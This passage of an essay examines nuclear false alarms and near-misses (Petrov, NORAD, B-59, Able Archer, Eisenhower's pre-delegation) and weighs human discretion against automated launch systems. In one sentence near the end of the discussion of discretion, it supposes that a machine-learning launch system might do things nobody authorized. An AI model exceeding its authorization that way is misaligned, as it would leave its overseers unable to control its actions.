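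Nobody can be sure what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very poor. An encyclopedia article reposted by RallyPoint, an American military website, says his superiors might have launched a strike. It also cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also thinks it unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly.

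The sceptics have the stronger case. A wrong report from Petrov would have gone to people who also had radars, and within minutes those radars would have shown no missiles. The Russian statement supports this case less than it seems to, since a government has every reason to describe its nuclear procedures as careful, and people might ignore a written requirement for confirmation in a panic. The popular claim that Petrov saved the world assumes that everyone above him would have failed to catch the error, though he probably did spare the Soviet leadership some very dangerous minutes.

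### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. A radar in north-western Russia worked correctly and detected the rocket, which looked to the operators like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine.

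A single missile was enough to worry the Russians because an attacker might explode one warhead high above Russia to blind its radars and disrupt its communications before the main attack. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles would have been dangerous against such an attack.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for communicating with his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Forden has argued that Russian satellites also helped, because they showed no launches from American missile fields. Russia was also on fairly good terms with the United States, and a surprise attack would have made little political sense.

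By Yeltsin's account, this alarm went higher up the chain of command than the American ones, which never reached Carter while they were happening. That does not show that he came close to ordering a launch, because the briefcase is for opening communications, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reasons to tell the public that he was in command. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that individuals have several times prevented nuclear use, often by disobeying protocol. But in 1995, as in June 1980, people seem mostly to have followed the protocol, which was to keep watching and check other sources.

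### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

P(attack) is the *prior*, the probability of an attack before anyone sees the alarm. The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000.

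In 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would report 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. Although the sensor is very good, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real attacks, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

Suppose that in a crisis the prior probability of an attack is 1 per cent. An alarm from the same sensor would then indicate a real attack about 91 per cent of the time. If a second sensor that detects 95 per cent of attacks detects nothing, the probability of a real attack falls to about 33 per cent.

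| Prior | What the sensors report | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | The first gives an alarm | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 | The first gives an alarm | About 91% |
| 1 in 100 | The first gives an alarm, the second is silent | About 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Both give an alarm | About 90% |

The last row assumes that the second sensor also gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Two alarms are then much stronger evidence of an attack than one, even on an ordinary day, but only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. Satellites and radars should err independently, and Hart and Goldwater call their pairing a "fundamental and critical design feature". The pairing does not help if an error enters after the two data streams merge, because the second report then repeats the first one's mistake.

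The same calculation can include Petrov's point about the five missiles. Suppose, again for illustration, that one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then lower the probability of a real attack from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent. If Petrov had believed that one real attack in ten would start with a few missiles aimed at the leadership or the radars, the probability would have been about 67 per cent. His conclusion therefore depended heavily on what he believed about American strategy.

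In 1979 and 1980 the real warning system gave serious false alarms more often than the imaginary one. They led to four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about one every 137 days. At that rate, instead of one in 1,000, the chance that a warning during a crisis was real would fall from 91 per cent to about 58 per cent, so a commander who knew the system's record would have been right to trust it less.

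But a 58 per cent chance of an attack, or even 33, would not reassure someone deciding whether to launch before the warheads land. The rule gives the probability of an attack but does not set how high it must be before a president should fire. That threshold also depends on what he would lose by waiting, and a country with submarines at sea loses much less by waiting than one whose forces would not survive.

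### The dispute over near misses

Some historians and strategists think that writers have exaggerated these incidents. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, argues that prudence and effective safeguards, more than luck, explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that nuclear-armed states have gone through decades of crises and wars without using nuclear weapons, and suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was in 1962.

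The American records give this view a good deal of support. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. Starting a bomber's engines protects the aircraft without sending it to attack, and the crew can switch them off again. Senior civilians and officers would have had to take many more steps before any nuclear strike. Harold Brown told Carter that the "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action.

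Other officials were more concerned. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. Carter put an exclamation mark beside Brown's statement that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The engineers were therefore less certain of the cause than they had sounded.

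Counting the steps left before a launch is a reasonable way to measure how close a false alarm came to causing one, but it can mislead if the steps are not independent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), as summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have been much more dangerous during a confrontation or alongside a Soviet missile test. The duty officer, NORAD's commander and the president would all have been readier to believe the same warning, because each would already have thought an attack more likely.

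Soviet forces might also have reacted to the American response to a false alarm. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

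Tertrais and Gavin are probably right that none of the four alarms brought a government close to launching, though the Soviet and Russian evidence is much thinner than the American. That doesn't show the alarms were harmless, because they came when hardly anyone expected a war, with the partial exception of 1983, and so tested the warning systems only mildly. Very little is known about how the same officers would have responded to an alarm on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

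### What a machine could have doubted

A machine can apply Bayes' rule faster and more accurately than a frightened officer, and it can compare readings from two sensors. In some of these cases it would have done better than the people. A simple program that checked NORAD's message against the satellites and radars would have kept SAC from starting its engines on 6 June 1980. NORAD's remedy was largely a check of this kind, using software that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone in. GAO blamed the June failures partly on the lack of such checks.

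A machine with the power to fire might have held back in three of the four cases if its designers had required both satellites and radars to detect a mass attack first. In June 1980 neither type of sensor had detected anything, in 1983 the radars detected nothing, and in 1995 there was only one rocket. These three cases are the best objection to the claim that human doubt was essential.

The November 1979 false alarm would have been harder for an automatic launcher to handle, because the simulated attack had entered the computers that processed the warning data. A launcher that took its input from those computers might have received imaginary satellite and radar reports that agreed perfectly. No one had planned for this problem, but the officers coped with it because they could check the sensors directly. A designer could have built the same check into the launcher, but only after anticipating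 that NORAD's own test might appear on its live screens. After the incident, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

The ability to deal with a cause that nobody had anticipated is the clearest thing that a person added. In 1983, Petrov could also doubt the warning without knowing that sunlight on clouds had caused it. He knew that the system was new and unreliable, and that an attack with only five missiles would be strange. A program with fixed rules could have included a low estimate of the system's reliability, but the people who commissioned the satellites were unlikely to put one in.

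Knowledge of the political context is a more doubtful human advantage. A person who knows that relations are calm, or that the other government has just sent a delegation, can lower the prior probability of an attack. A machine needs somebody to supply that probability, and there is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to calculate it. But people don't know it either, and may get it badly wrong. An officer who has heard for months that the enemy is planning a surprise attack will start from a high prior for every signal on the screen. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out that a real attack might follow stray or erroneous data. Officers who had just dismissed one alarm might then be slow to believe the next.

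### Learning from attacks that never happened

Better sensors would help most when a second sensor contradicts the first. In the crisis example, if the second sensor caught 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 95 per cent and detected nothing, the probability of an attack would fall from 91 per cent to about 1 per cent, making it fairly safe to wait.

Machine learning could also improve the early part of the process, where there are real examples to learn from. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, and a huge number of natural heat sources. NORAD held thousands of display conferences over events that were not attacks, and a learning system could study those events too. A model trained on such records might well learn to tell sunlit cloud from rocket exhaust.

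Developers would still have only simulations of a full attack to train a detector on. A test launch shows what one missile looks like, but not how an enemy would combine hundreds of them with jamming, decoys and attacks on the sensors. The false warning of November 1979 was a simulated Soviet attack. A detector trained on similar simulations would have immediately classified it as an attack, with high confidence.

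The lack of data also makes such a system very hard to test. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. To show by experience alone that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, its operators would need about 300,000 days without one, or more than 800 years. To show that it detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, they would need to see it detect about 300 real attacks without a miss. Engineers do test the parts separately and reason about how they fit together. But in November 1979 test data reached the live screens in a way that nobody could afterwards reproduce, and in June 1980 a single faulty chip could produce a false warning of attack because the messages used to check the line had the same format as real warnings.

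Fewer false alarms would mean fewer chances for a disaster, but each remaining false alarm would be more convincing. If the sensor in the crisis example gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, about 99 per cent of its alarms would signal a real attack. An officer who had never seen the system fail might trust it even more than that. He would then have almost no reason to doubt a false alarm unless another sensor showed no attack or he had information that the system lacked.

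## Personal responsibility: subordinates who held back and subordinates who exceeded orders

An officer who has no reason to doubt a warning or an order can still decline to act on it because he knows he would be responsible for the act and the deaths it caused. This *personal responsibility* differs from legal authority, the right to give or carry out an order, and from obedience, doing what someone with authority has ordered. A missile crew can obey an order to turn its keys and feel that the president is responsible for the killing. An officer who fires without orders is responsible even though he has no authority to fire.

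Writers on nuclear close calls usually say that personal responsibility makes people hold back, as Petrov did when he declined to confirm an attack. It could also make people act, if they expect to be blamed for doing nothing. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the officers of one Soviet submarine decided not to use a nuclear torpedo, while Soviet generals in Cuba, acting without permission, ordered an American plane shot down.

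### The captain of B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the yield of each warhead at 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The American crews hunting the submarines did not know about these weapons. They had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves without attacking them, using practice depth charges the size of hand grenades.

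Washington sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal. The submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). But Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that Moscow passed it on by radio and that the captain of B-59 received it.

Destroyers and aircraft trapped B-59 south-west of Bermuda on 27 October. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was on board with Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the four-submarine brigade. Popular accounts, including National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), describe Arkhipov as the flotilla's commander. But *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, a memoir by B-36's captain, Dubivko, places the brigade's commander on another submarine.

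In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, the head of the radio-intercept team, recalls that the submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. After about four hours of this, the Americans dropped something louder than before. According to Orlov, Savitsky could not reach Moscow by radio and thought that war might already have begun. He lost his temper and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

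Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the submarine had surfaced. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a talk he gave in Moscow the year before he died, Arkhipov (1997) said that American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells. He asked his audience to imagine that the captain had instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. Arkhipov said that the captain was actually too dazzled by a searchlight to give any orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing to one side. Arkhipov did not mention his own role or any order to ready the nuclear torpedo.

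Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, combined parts of both stories in a 2012 interview described by the National Security Archive (2022). According to Ketov, Savitsky panicked on the tower and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

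Savitsky may have ordered the torpedo readied twice. Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, as Peace News summarises it, draws on the memories of two more crew members, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov. Both said that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. Leonenko added that Savitsky gave the order again after the planes appeared, and that Arkhipov shouted down to stop the preparations.

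None of this testimony is very strong. Arkhipov was the only witness to the scene on the tower who described it in public, and he was defending the navy against a newspaper article he hated. Burr and Blanton report that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, so Ketov seems to have changed his mind by 2012. A draft report the commanders wrote in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59, which is consistent with either a cover-up or a story that grew later. Drent doubts there was gunfire, because the planes the Russians accused of strafing carried no machine guns. An American sailor remembered a plane dropping bright flares to trigger its cameras, and Savitsky may have mistaken them for an attack.

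Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at some point, and Arkhipov probably helped calm him. It is much less certain that the crew came close to firing. In October 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told a conference in Havana that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a line that the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes. Later that month, Burr and Blanton wrote more cautiously that the commanders were highly disciplined and unlikely to use nuclear weapons deliberately. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident, with the men exhausted and their machines failing.

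It is also unclear how much personal responsibility influenced Arkhipov's intervention. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov pointed out something that Savitsky had missed, rather than refusing to take part in a killing. He had a few seconds to do so because a stairway was blocked.

Responsibility may even have pushed Savitsky towards firing. In Orlov's account he shouted that the crew would not disgrace the navy, and he had reason to fear disgrace. Dubivko recalls that a naval commission accused the captains of breaking the rules on secrecy. A staff officer told Dubivko that the marshal who heard the captains' reports had said he would sooner have sunk than surfaced. But Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the navy, wrote on one of the commission's reports that the commander had known best how to act and that nobody should punish the captains.

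### Did three officers have to agree?

In the best-known version, Savitsky could not fire unless Arkhipov and Maslennikov both agreed, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic gives this as the usual account but warns that the details are controversial. Peace News states it as fact without giving a source. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, says instead that the three men had privately promised to vote if they lost contact with Moscow, and that two voted to fire. A newspaper article on the National Security Archive's website (2022) reports that the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, who has interviewed several of the submariners, said two other officers would have had to confirm the order.

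Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions a vote or a consent rule. Drent finds that the main books disagree about who could authorize the nuclear torpedo. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen submariners, wrote that only the defence minister could authorize it. Peter Huchthausen, an American naval officer who served on one of the destroyers, wrote that the captains also received looser oral instructions.

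Ketov remembered such instructions. Brent Stricker, who teaches international law at the US Naval War College, quotes him as saying that an admiral allowed the captains to use the nuclear torpedo in three cases: if an attack made a hole in the hull while the submarine was underwater, if an attack made one while it was on the surface, or if Moscow ordered the torpedo's use. The admiral then advised them to use the nuclear weapon first and work out what to do afterwards.

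Stricker writes that a special officer slept beside each nuclear torpedo and alone held the keys needed to load it. In Huchthausen's account, the captain of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, partly to impress his political officer, and the special officer warned him that he could not arm the nuclear one without permission from headquarters. Huchthausen invented some of his dialogue, so the story is weak evidence of the exact rule.

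Nobody has published a written order requiring three officers to consent, and Russia has not declassified its records of the operation. Arkhipov may therefore have had no formal veto, only the ability to persuade Savitsky. If so, the crew was lucky that Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

Ketov remembered instructions that a machine could have followed more strictly than Savitsky did. It would not have fired, because B-59 had no hole in its hull and no order from Moscow. Arkhipov quoted a looser written instruction, which allowed conventional weapons in reply to "an armed attack". If that rule had also covered the nuclear torpedo, a machine would have had to determine whether explosions beside the hull or flashes from a plane amounted to an attack. It might have made the same mistake as Savitsky, without Arkhipov there to correct it.

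Some American sailors also stretched their orders. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented having to use only practice charges. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which delayed the explosion until the grenade was close to the submarine. Drent says American ships routinely dropped grenades in exercises with their own submarines, so this may not have been a serious breach. But it helps explain why Orlov's crew thought the attacks were becoming heavier.

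### The plane over Cuba and the reply that Kennedy withheld

That morning a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had not approved the attack. Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), describes how two generals, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, tracked the plane for over an hour and worried that it was photographing their positions. Their commander, General Issa Pliyev, had kept the decision to fire for himself, but they could not find him. The plane was about to leave Cuban airspace, so they gave the order on their own.

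The Soviet officers had some reason to think the fighting was starting, because they expected an American attack at any moment and Cuban gunners had begun firing at low-flying American planes on Fidel Castro's orders. Malinovsky, the defence minister, later told them only that they had been too hasty. They had acted on their own judgement and were ready to answer for it, but their action made the crisis worse.

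Kennedy's advisers had already agreed on how to respond if a U-2 was lost to hostile action. According to ExComm's record of action for 23 October, the president expected a recommendation to attack the responsible missile site immediately. If he was unavailable and the evidence was very clear, McNamara could order the attack himself.

The Joint Chiefs took the shooting for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. Dino Brugioni, then a CIA photograph analyst, wrote in *Eyeball to Eyeball* (1991) that General LeMay's staff began preparing fighters to destroy the site. The White House telephoned to say that the fighters must not take off without a direct order from the president. Kennedy decided to wait, let the reconnaissance flights continue the next day and respond if anyone fired on them again. Robert Kennedy recalled in his memoir that his brother was less worried about the first step of escalation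 than about the fourth and fifth.

Kennedy did not know that two generals had acted without permission. He held back because he was responsible for whatever might follow and was still looking for a settlement. His restraint is better evidence for the value of a human pause than the B-59 incident, since the plan and the discussion survive in records and recordings from the time.

Suppose a system had carried out the plan of 23 October automatically. Its designers would have had to replace "hostile action" with a precise condition, which might have been the loss of a plane within range of a missile site whose radar was tracking it. That condition would have been met on 27 October, and the system would have attacked the site, probably killing Soviet soldiers. The attack could have come before Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin that evening to offer the secret trade over Turkey.

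ExComm had also discussed destroying all the anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba if attacks on American planes continued, and Cuban gunners fired on other planes that afternoon. A system that counted those shots as a second attack could have moved on to that wider strike within hours.

War would not have followed automatically. Soviet leaders might have accepted the loss of one missile site in exchange for one plane, and Malinovsky had just forbidden the use of tactical nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. But Khrushchev said he had ordered retaliation for any American attack, and he would have been deciding whether to withdraw the missiles just after Americans killed his soldiers.

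ExComm never meant the plan to be automatic, so a defender of automation could object to the example. The plan called for a recommendation, and somebody still had to approve the attack. The example is still useful because experienced officials wrote the rule during the crisis, only four days before it applied, and it did not fit the situation. They assumed they could infer Moscow's intentions from the loss of a plane.

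If a system that fired only on Pliyev's order had controlled the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, Anderson would probably have flown home.

| | Kennedy decides on the reply | A system carries out the plan of 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet generals can fire on their own judgement** | The generals shoot down the U-2 and the United States does not retaliate, as happened | The generals shoot down the U-2 and the United States attacks the missile site |
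| **Soviet missiles fire only on Pliyev's order** | The U-2 probably returns safely | The U-2 probably returns safely and the system does nothing |

In this case strict obedience would have helped in Cuba but done harm in Washington, because the people in Cuba could choose to start an escalation that Kennedy could then choose to stop.

### General Perroots and Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert in response. General Leonard Perroots was the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their alert too, Perroots advised against it because he thought there was too little evidence.

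In its 1990 review, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that Perroots's decision was fortunate but ill-informed, and that he had followed his instincts without much guidance. Perroots said something similar in a 1989 letter. He had since learned that a Soviet order had put an entire air army on alert, including preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He was not certain what he would have advised if he had known that in 1983.

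Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. The National Security Archive (2018) argues that the Soviet fear of attack was real, citing orders that made Western first-strike plans the main subject of Soviet intelligence reporting. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders did not believe NATO was about to attack. If Miles is right, raising the American alert level would probably have been less risky than it looks.

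If the National Security Archive is right, Perroots may have helped prevent a dangerous chain of alerts. A system designed to raise the American alert whenever Soviet forces raised theirs would have done so, but a human analyst with better information might have raised it too. Perroots accepted some responsibility by holding back, since an attack on unprepared forces would have been partly his fault. He could accept it partly because he did not know how alarming the Soviet preparations were.

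### The story from Okinawa

Nobody gave an order to use nuclear weapons aboard B-59, in Washington or during Able Archer, so nobody refused one. One story describes such a refusal, but the evidence for it is poor.

*The Okinawa Missiles of October*, a 2015 article by Aaron Tovish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is based mainly on the account of John Bordne, who had served with nuclear cruise missiles on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American control. Bordne said that several crews received a launch order with valid codes in the early hours of 28 October 1962. In his account, Captain William Bassett, the senior officer, was suspicious because American forces were not on their highest alert and most of his missiles had targets outside the Soviet Union. Bassett delayed and asked for confirmation. A lieutenant at another site wanted to go ahead, so Bassett sent two armed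 men to shoot him if he tried to launch. An order to stand down then arrived.

Bassett had died in 2011. A second veteran supported the story, but only anonymously, to a Japanese reporter. Other men who had served in the missile units told the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the incident never happened and that parts of the story did not fit the procedures they used. No document from 1962 has confirmed the story, so it should count for very little as evidence that officers would refuse a mistaken launch order.

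### Discretion to refuse and discretion to fire

A government that wants its officers to be able to stop a disastrous order has to give them some physical control and some room for judgement. The same control and judgement may let them start a war. It can reduce that danger by taking away their discretion, but then they can no longer correct its mistakes. (Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates even more discretion, is a separate matter.)

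Requiring several people to agree makes an unjustified launch less likely but makes it more likely that a valid order will be blocked. Suppose each of three officers on a submarine has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to fire without good cause and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a valid order. If the captain decides alone, both risks are 10 per cent. If all three have to agree and each decides independently, the chance that they fire without good cause is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them blocks a valid order is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

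A consent rule lets officers block a response to a real attack, which would be a failure, as well as a response to a false alarm, which might save millions of lives. The officers would also not be fully independent, because the same heat would exhaust them and the same explosions would alarm them. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov was useful because he had seen something different from what Savitsky saw.

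Refusal counts for less in the American land-based missile force. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch, so a single crew can neither fire alone nor stop the others by refusing. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead about 81 per cent of the time. This arrangement is sensible if the main worry is that the Soviet Union might doubt American retaliation, but much less so if it is that the president might be mistaken.

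Unless it malfunctions, a machine with fixed rules will never fire out of anger or fear of disgrace, and it will never balk at an order. A government gains from using one if it has more to fear from its officers than from its own mistaken orders. Designers could program the machine to reject some orders, such as any launch during peacetime, but they would have to list those cases in advance, and the leaders whose orders it was supposed to check could have the list changed.

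Whether a machine reliably follows orders depends on its design. A machine-learning system may do things that nobody authorized, and then the government would have given up the chance that a person would refuse an order without gaining a system that always follows them.

The historical record supports strict obedience by subordinates more than admirers of Arkhipov tend to admit. The two generals in Cuba certainly exceeded their orders, and Savitsky probably came close to doing so. No equally well documented case shows an officer refusing an order to launch. Savranskaya (2005), in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. The best example of useful discretion is Kennedy's, and he was the person entitled to change the policy.

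This comparison is slightly biased against refusal, because subordinates have had almost no chance to refuse. Officers have had thousands of chances to exceed their orders in tense situations, but as far as anyone knows, no government has ever given a real order to launch a nuclear missile at another nuclear power.

### Fisher's knife and Hering's question

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who studied negotiation, thought nuclear procedures made killing too abstract for the president. In *Preventing Nuclear War* (1981), he proposed putting the launch codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a butcher's knife. To get the codes, the president would have to kill the volunteer personally.

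Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified and said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that he might never order a launch. Fisher evidently thought this reaction proved his point, since a president who could not bring himself to kill one person ought to hesitate before killing millions.

The Pentagon's objection is stronger than it sounds. An enemy who believed that the president could not kill the volunteer might feel safer attacking. The knife would also make a justified order as hard to give as an unjustified one, and it would deter a decent president more than a ruthless one. Fisher's proposal is better as a test of whether leaders understand what they are ordering than as a workable procedure.

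Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s give some support to the idea that people are more likely to hold back when they must inflict harm directly. An experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, who was an actor and received none. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage. When they had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 12 of 40 did. In another version, somebody else pressed the switch while the volunteer did a minor related task, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Later critics, notably Gina Perry in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), have pointed out that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. The results may therefore overstate how many people would obey if the shocks were real, but the large differences between the versions are harder to dismiss.

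Major Harold Hering was training to join an American missile crew in 1973 when he asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The codes would prove that the order was genuine, but not that it was lawful. Ron Rosenbaum reports in *How the End Begins* (2011) that the air force held that Hering did not need to know. It removed him from the training and eventually discharged him.

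The air force had a real difficulty, because a crew in an underground capsule cannot examine the president or the evidence. If every crew had to be convinced that the president was sane before launching, an enemy could not be sure that anyone would retaliate. The law requires soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but the launch order a crew receives contains almost nothing that could be clearly unlawful.

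That does not answer Hering's question of whether anybody else had the power to check. The air force wanted officers to feel responsible for handling the weapons correctly but not for deciding whether to use them. If its training produces such officers, replacing the crews with a machine would remove relatively little of the human pause. Replacing the president, or the senior officers who talk to him, would remove much more, because they can still ask what is happening and change the decision.

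### Whether machines weaken the sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is the feeling that one is causing something to happen. Critics of automated weapons argue that working through a machine weakens this feeling, so people who would refuse to kill directly may let a system do it.

Psychologists sometimes measure people's sense of control indirectly. People tend to underestimate the time between a voluntary action and its result, but less so when they feel less in control. Berberian and colleagues used this method in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) with volunteers supervising a simulated aircraft. As the autopilot took over more of the task, the volunteers felt less in control and underestimated the time less. Caspar and colleagues, in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), found that volunteers also underestimated the time less when an experimenter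 ordered them to give another person a painful shock than when they chose freely.

These experiments support the claim that both automation and orders can make an action feel less like one's own. But judging a gap of less than a second is a very indirect measure of responsibility, and neither experiment showed that people with a weaker sense of agency were more willing to kill.

Köbis and colleagues tested behaviour more directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Volunteers earned more money by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could give a machine a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. Delegation increased dishonesty less when they had to write an explicit rule, perhaps because they then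 had to spell out the lie. The stakes were far smaller than in a nuclear crisis, but the experiment suggests that giving a machine a vague instruction can let people get a result they would be ashamed to produce themselves.

Distance, however, apparently did not spare American drone pilots from distress. Otto and Webber (2013) compared them with pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental-health diagnoses after adjusting for age and other differences. Long shifts could explain some of the drone pilots' distress. Their work also differs from that of missile crews in an important way, because they may watch a person for hours before firing and then see the body, while a missile crew never sees its target.

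People who set the conditions for an automated response are responsible for what it does, and a court could hold them to account. Defenders of such systems can fairly say that automation shifts responsibility rather than eliminating it. But the responsible officials approved a general rule months or years earlier, for an attack they could only imagine. They might feel the weight of that decision, but they could act on that feeling to stop the response only if they had a way to switch the system off and enough time to do it.

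## Authority handed over in advance: pre-delegation and the Soviet Perimeter system

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to fire whenever it gives a proper order and never at any other time. Political scientist Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) calls this the "always/never" dilemma, because measures that help with one goal usually hurt the other. Letting only the president release the weapons stops a rogue officer from starting a war, but an enemy might then prevent retaliation by killing the president. If a dozen generals can also release them, the enemy has to kill them all, but any of them might fire by mistake.

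General Andrian Danilevich directed the writing of the Soviet General Staff's main work on strategy. In a 1992 interview published by the National Security Archive, he said the Soviets first made sure nobody could launch a weapon without authority, and then faced "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. The United States acted in roughly the reverse order, giving its generals authority in advance in the 1950s and beginning to fit coded locks in the 1960s.

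### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower first let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack in the mid-1950s. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957, and officials spent more than two years turning it into detailed instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) names the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands among the officers who received this authority. They could use it only after a large attack, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as they could communicate with the president or his successor.

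A commander's authority depended on the target. According to the National Security Archive's description of a summary McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Lyndon Johnson in 1964, senior commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch, without consulting anyone. Eisenhower had thought this "a very much less serious matter" than other uses, because the explosions would be far from cities. In other cases a commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president, unless doing so would endanger his command. If the head of SAC could not reach the president and Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States, he had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory. Commanders overseas could strike the forces attacking them, but could not strike the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack.

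The instructions also required commanders to establish some facts first. One condition in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is that a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved. The matching *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn the crews of manned aircraft that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. Some of the pause could therefore continue after bombers took off, but not after missiles were launched.

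The weakest limit was on the kind of attack that allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons. Burr points out that the instructions for forces overseas mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

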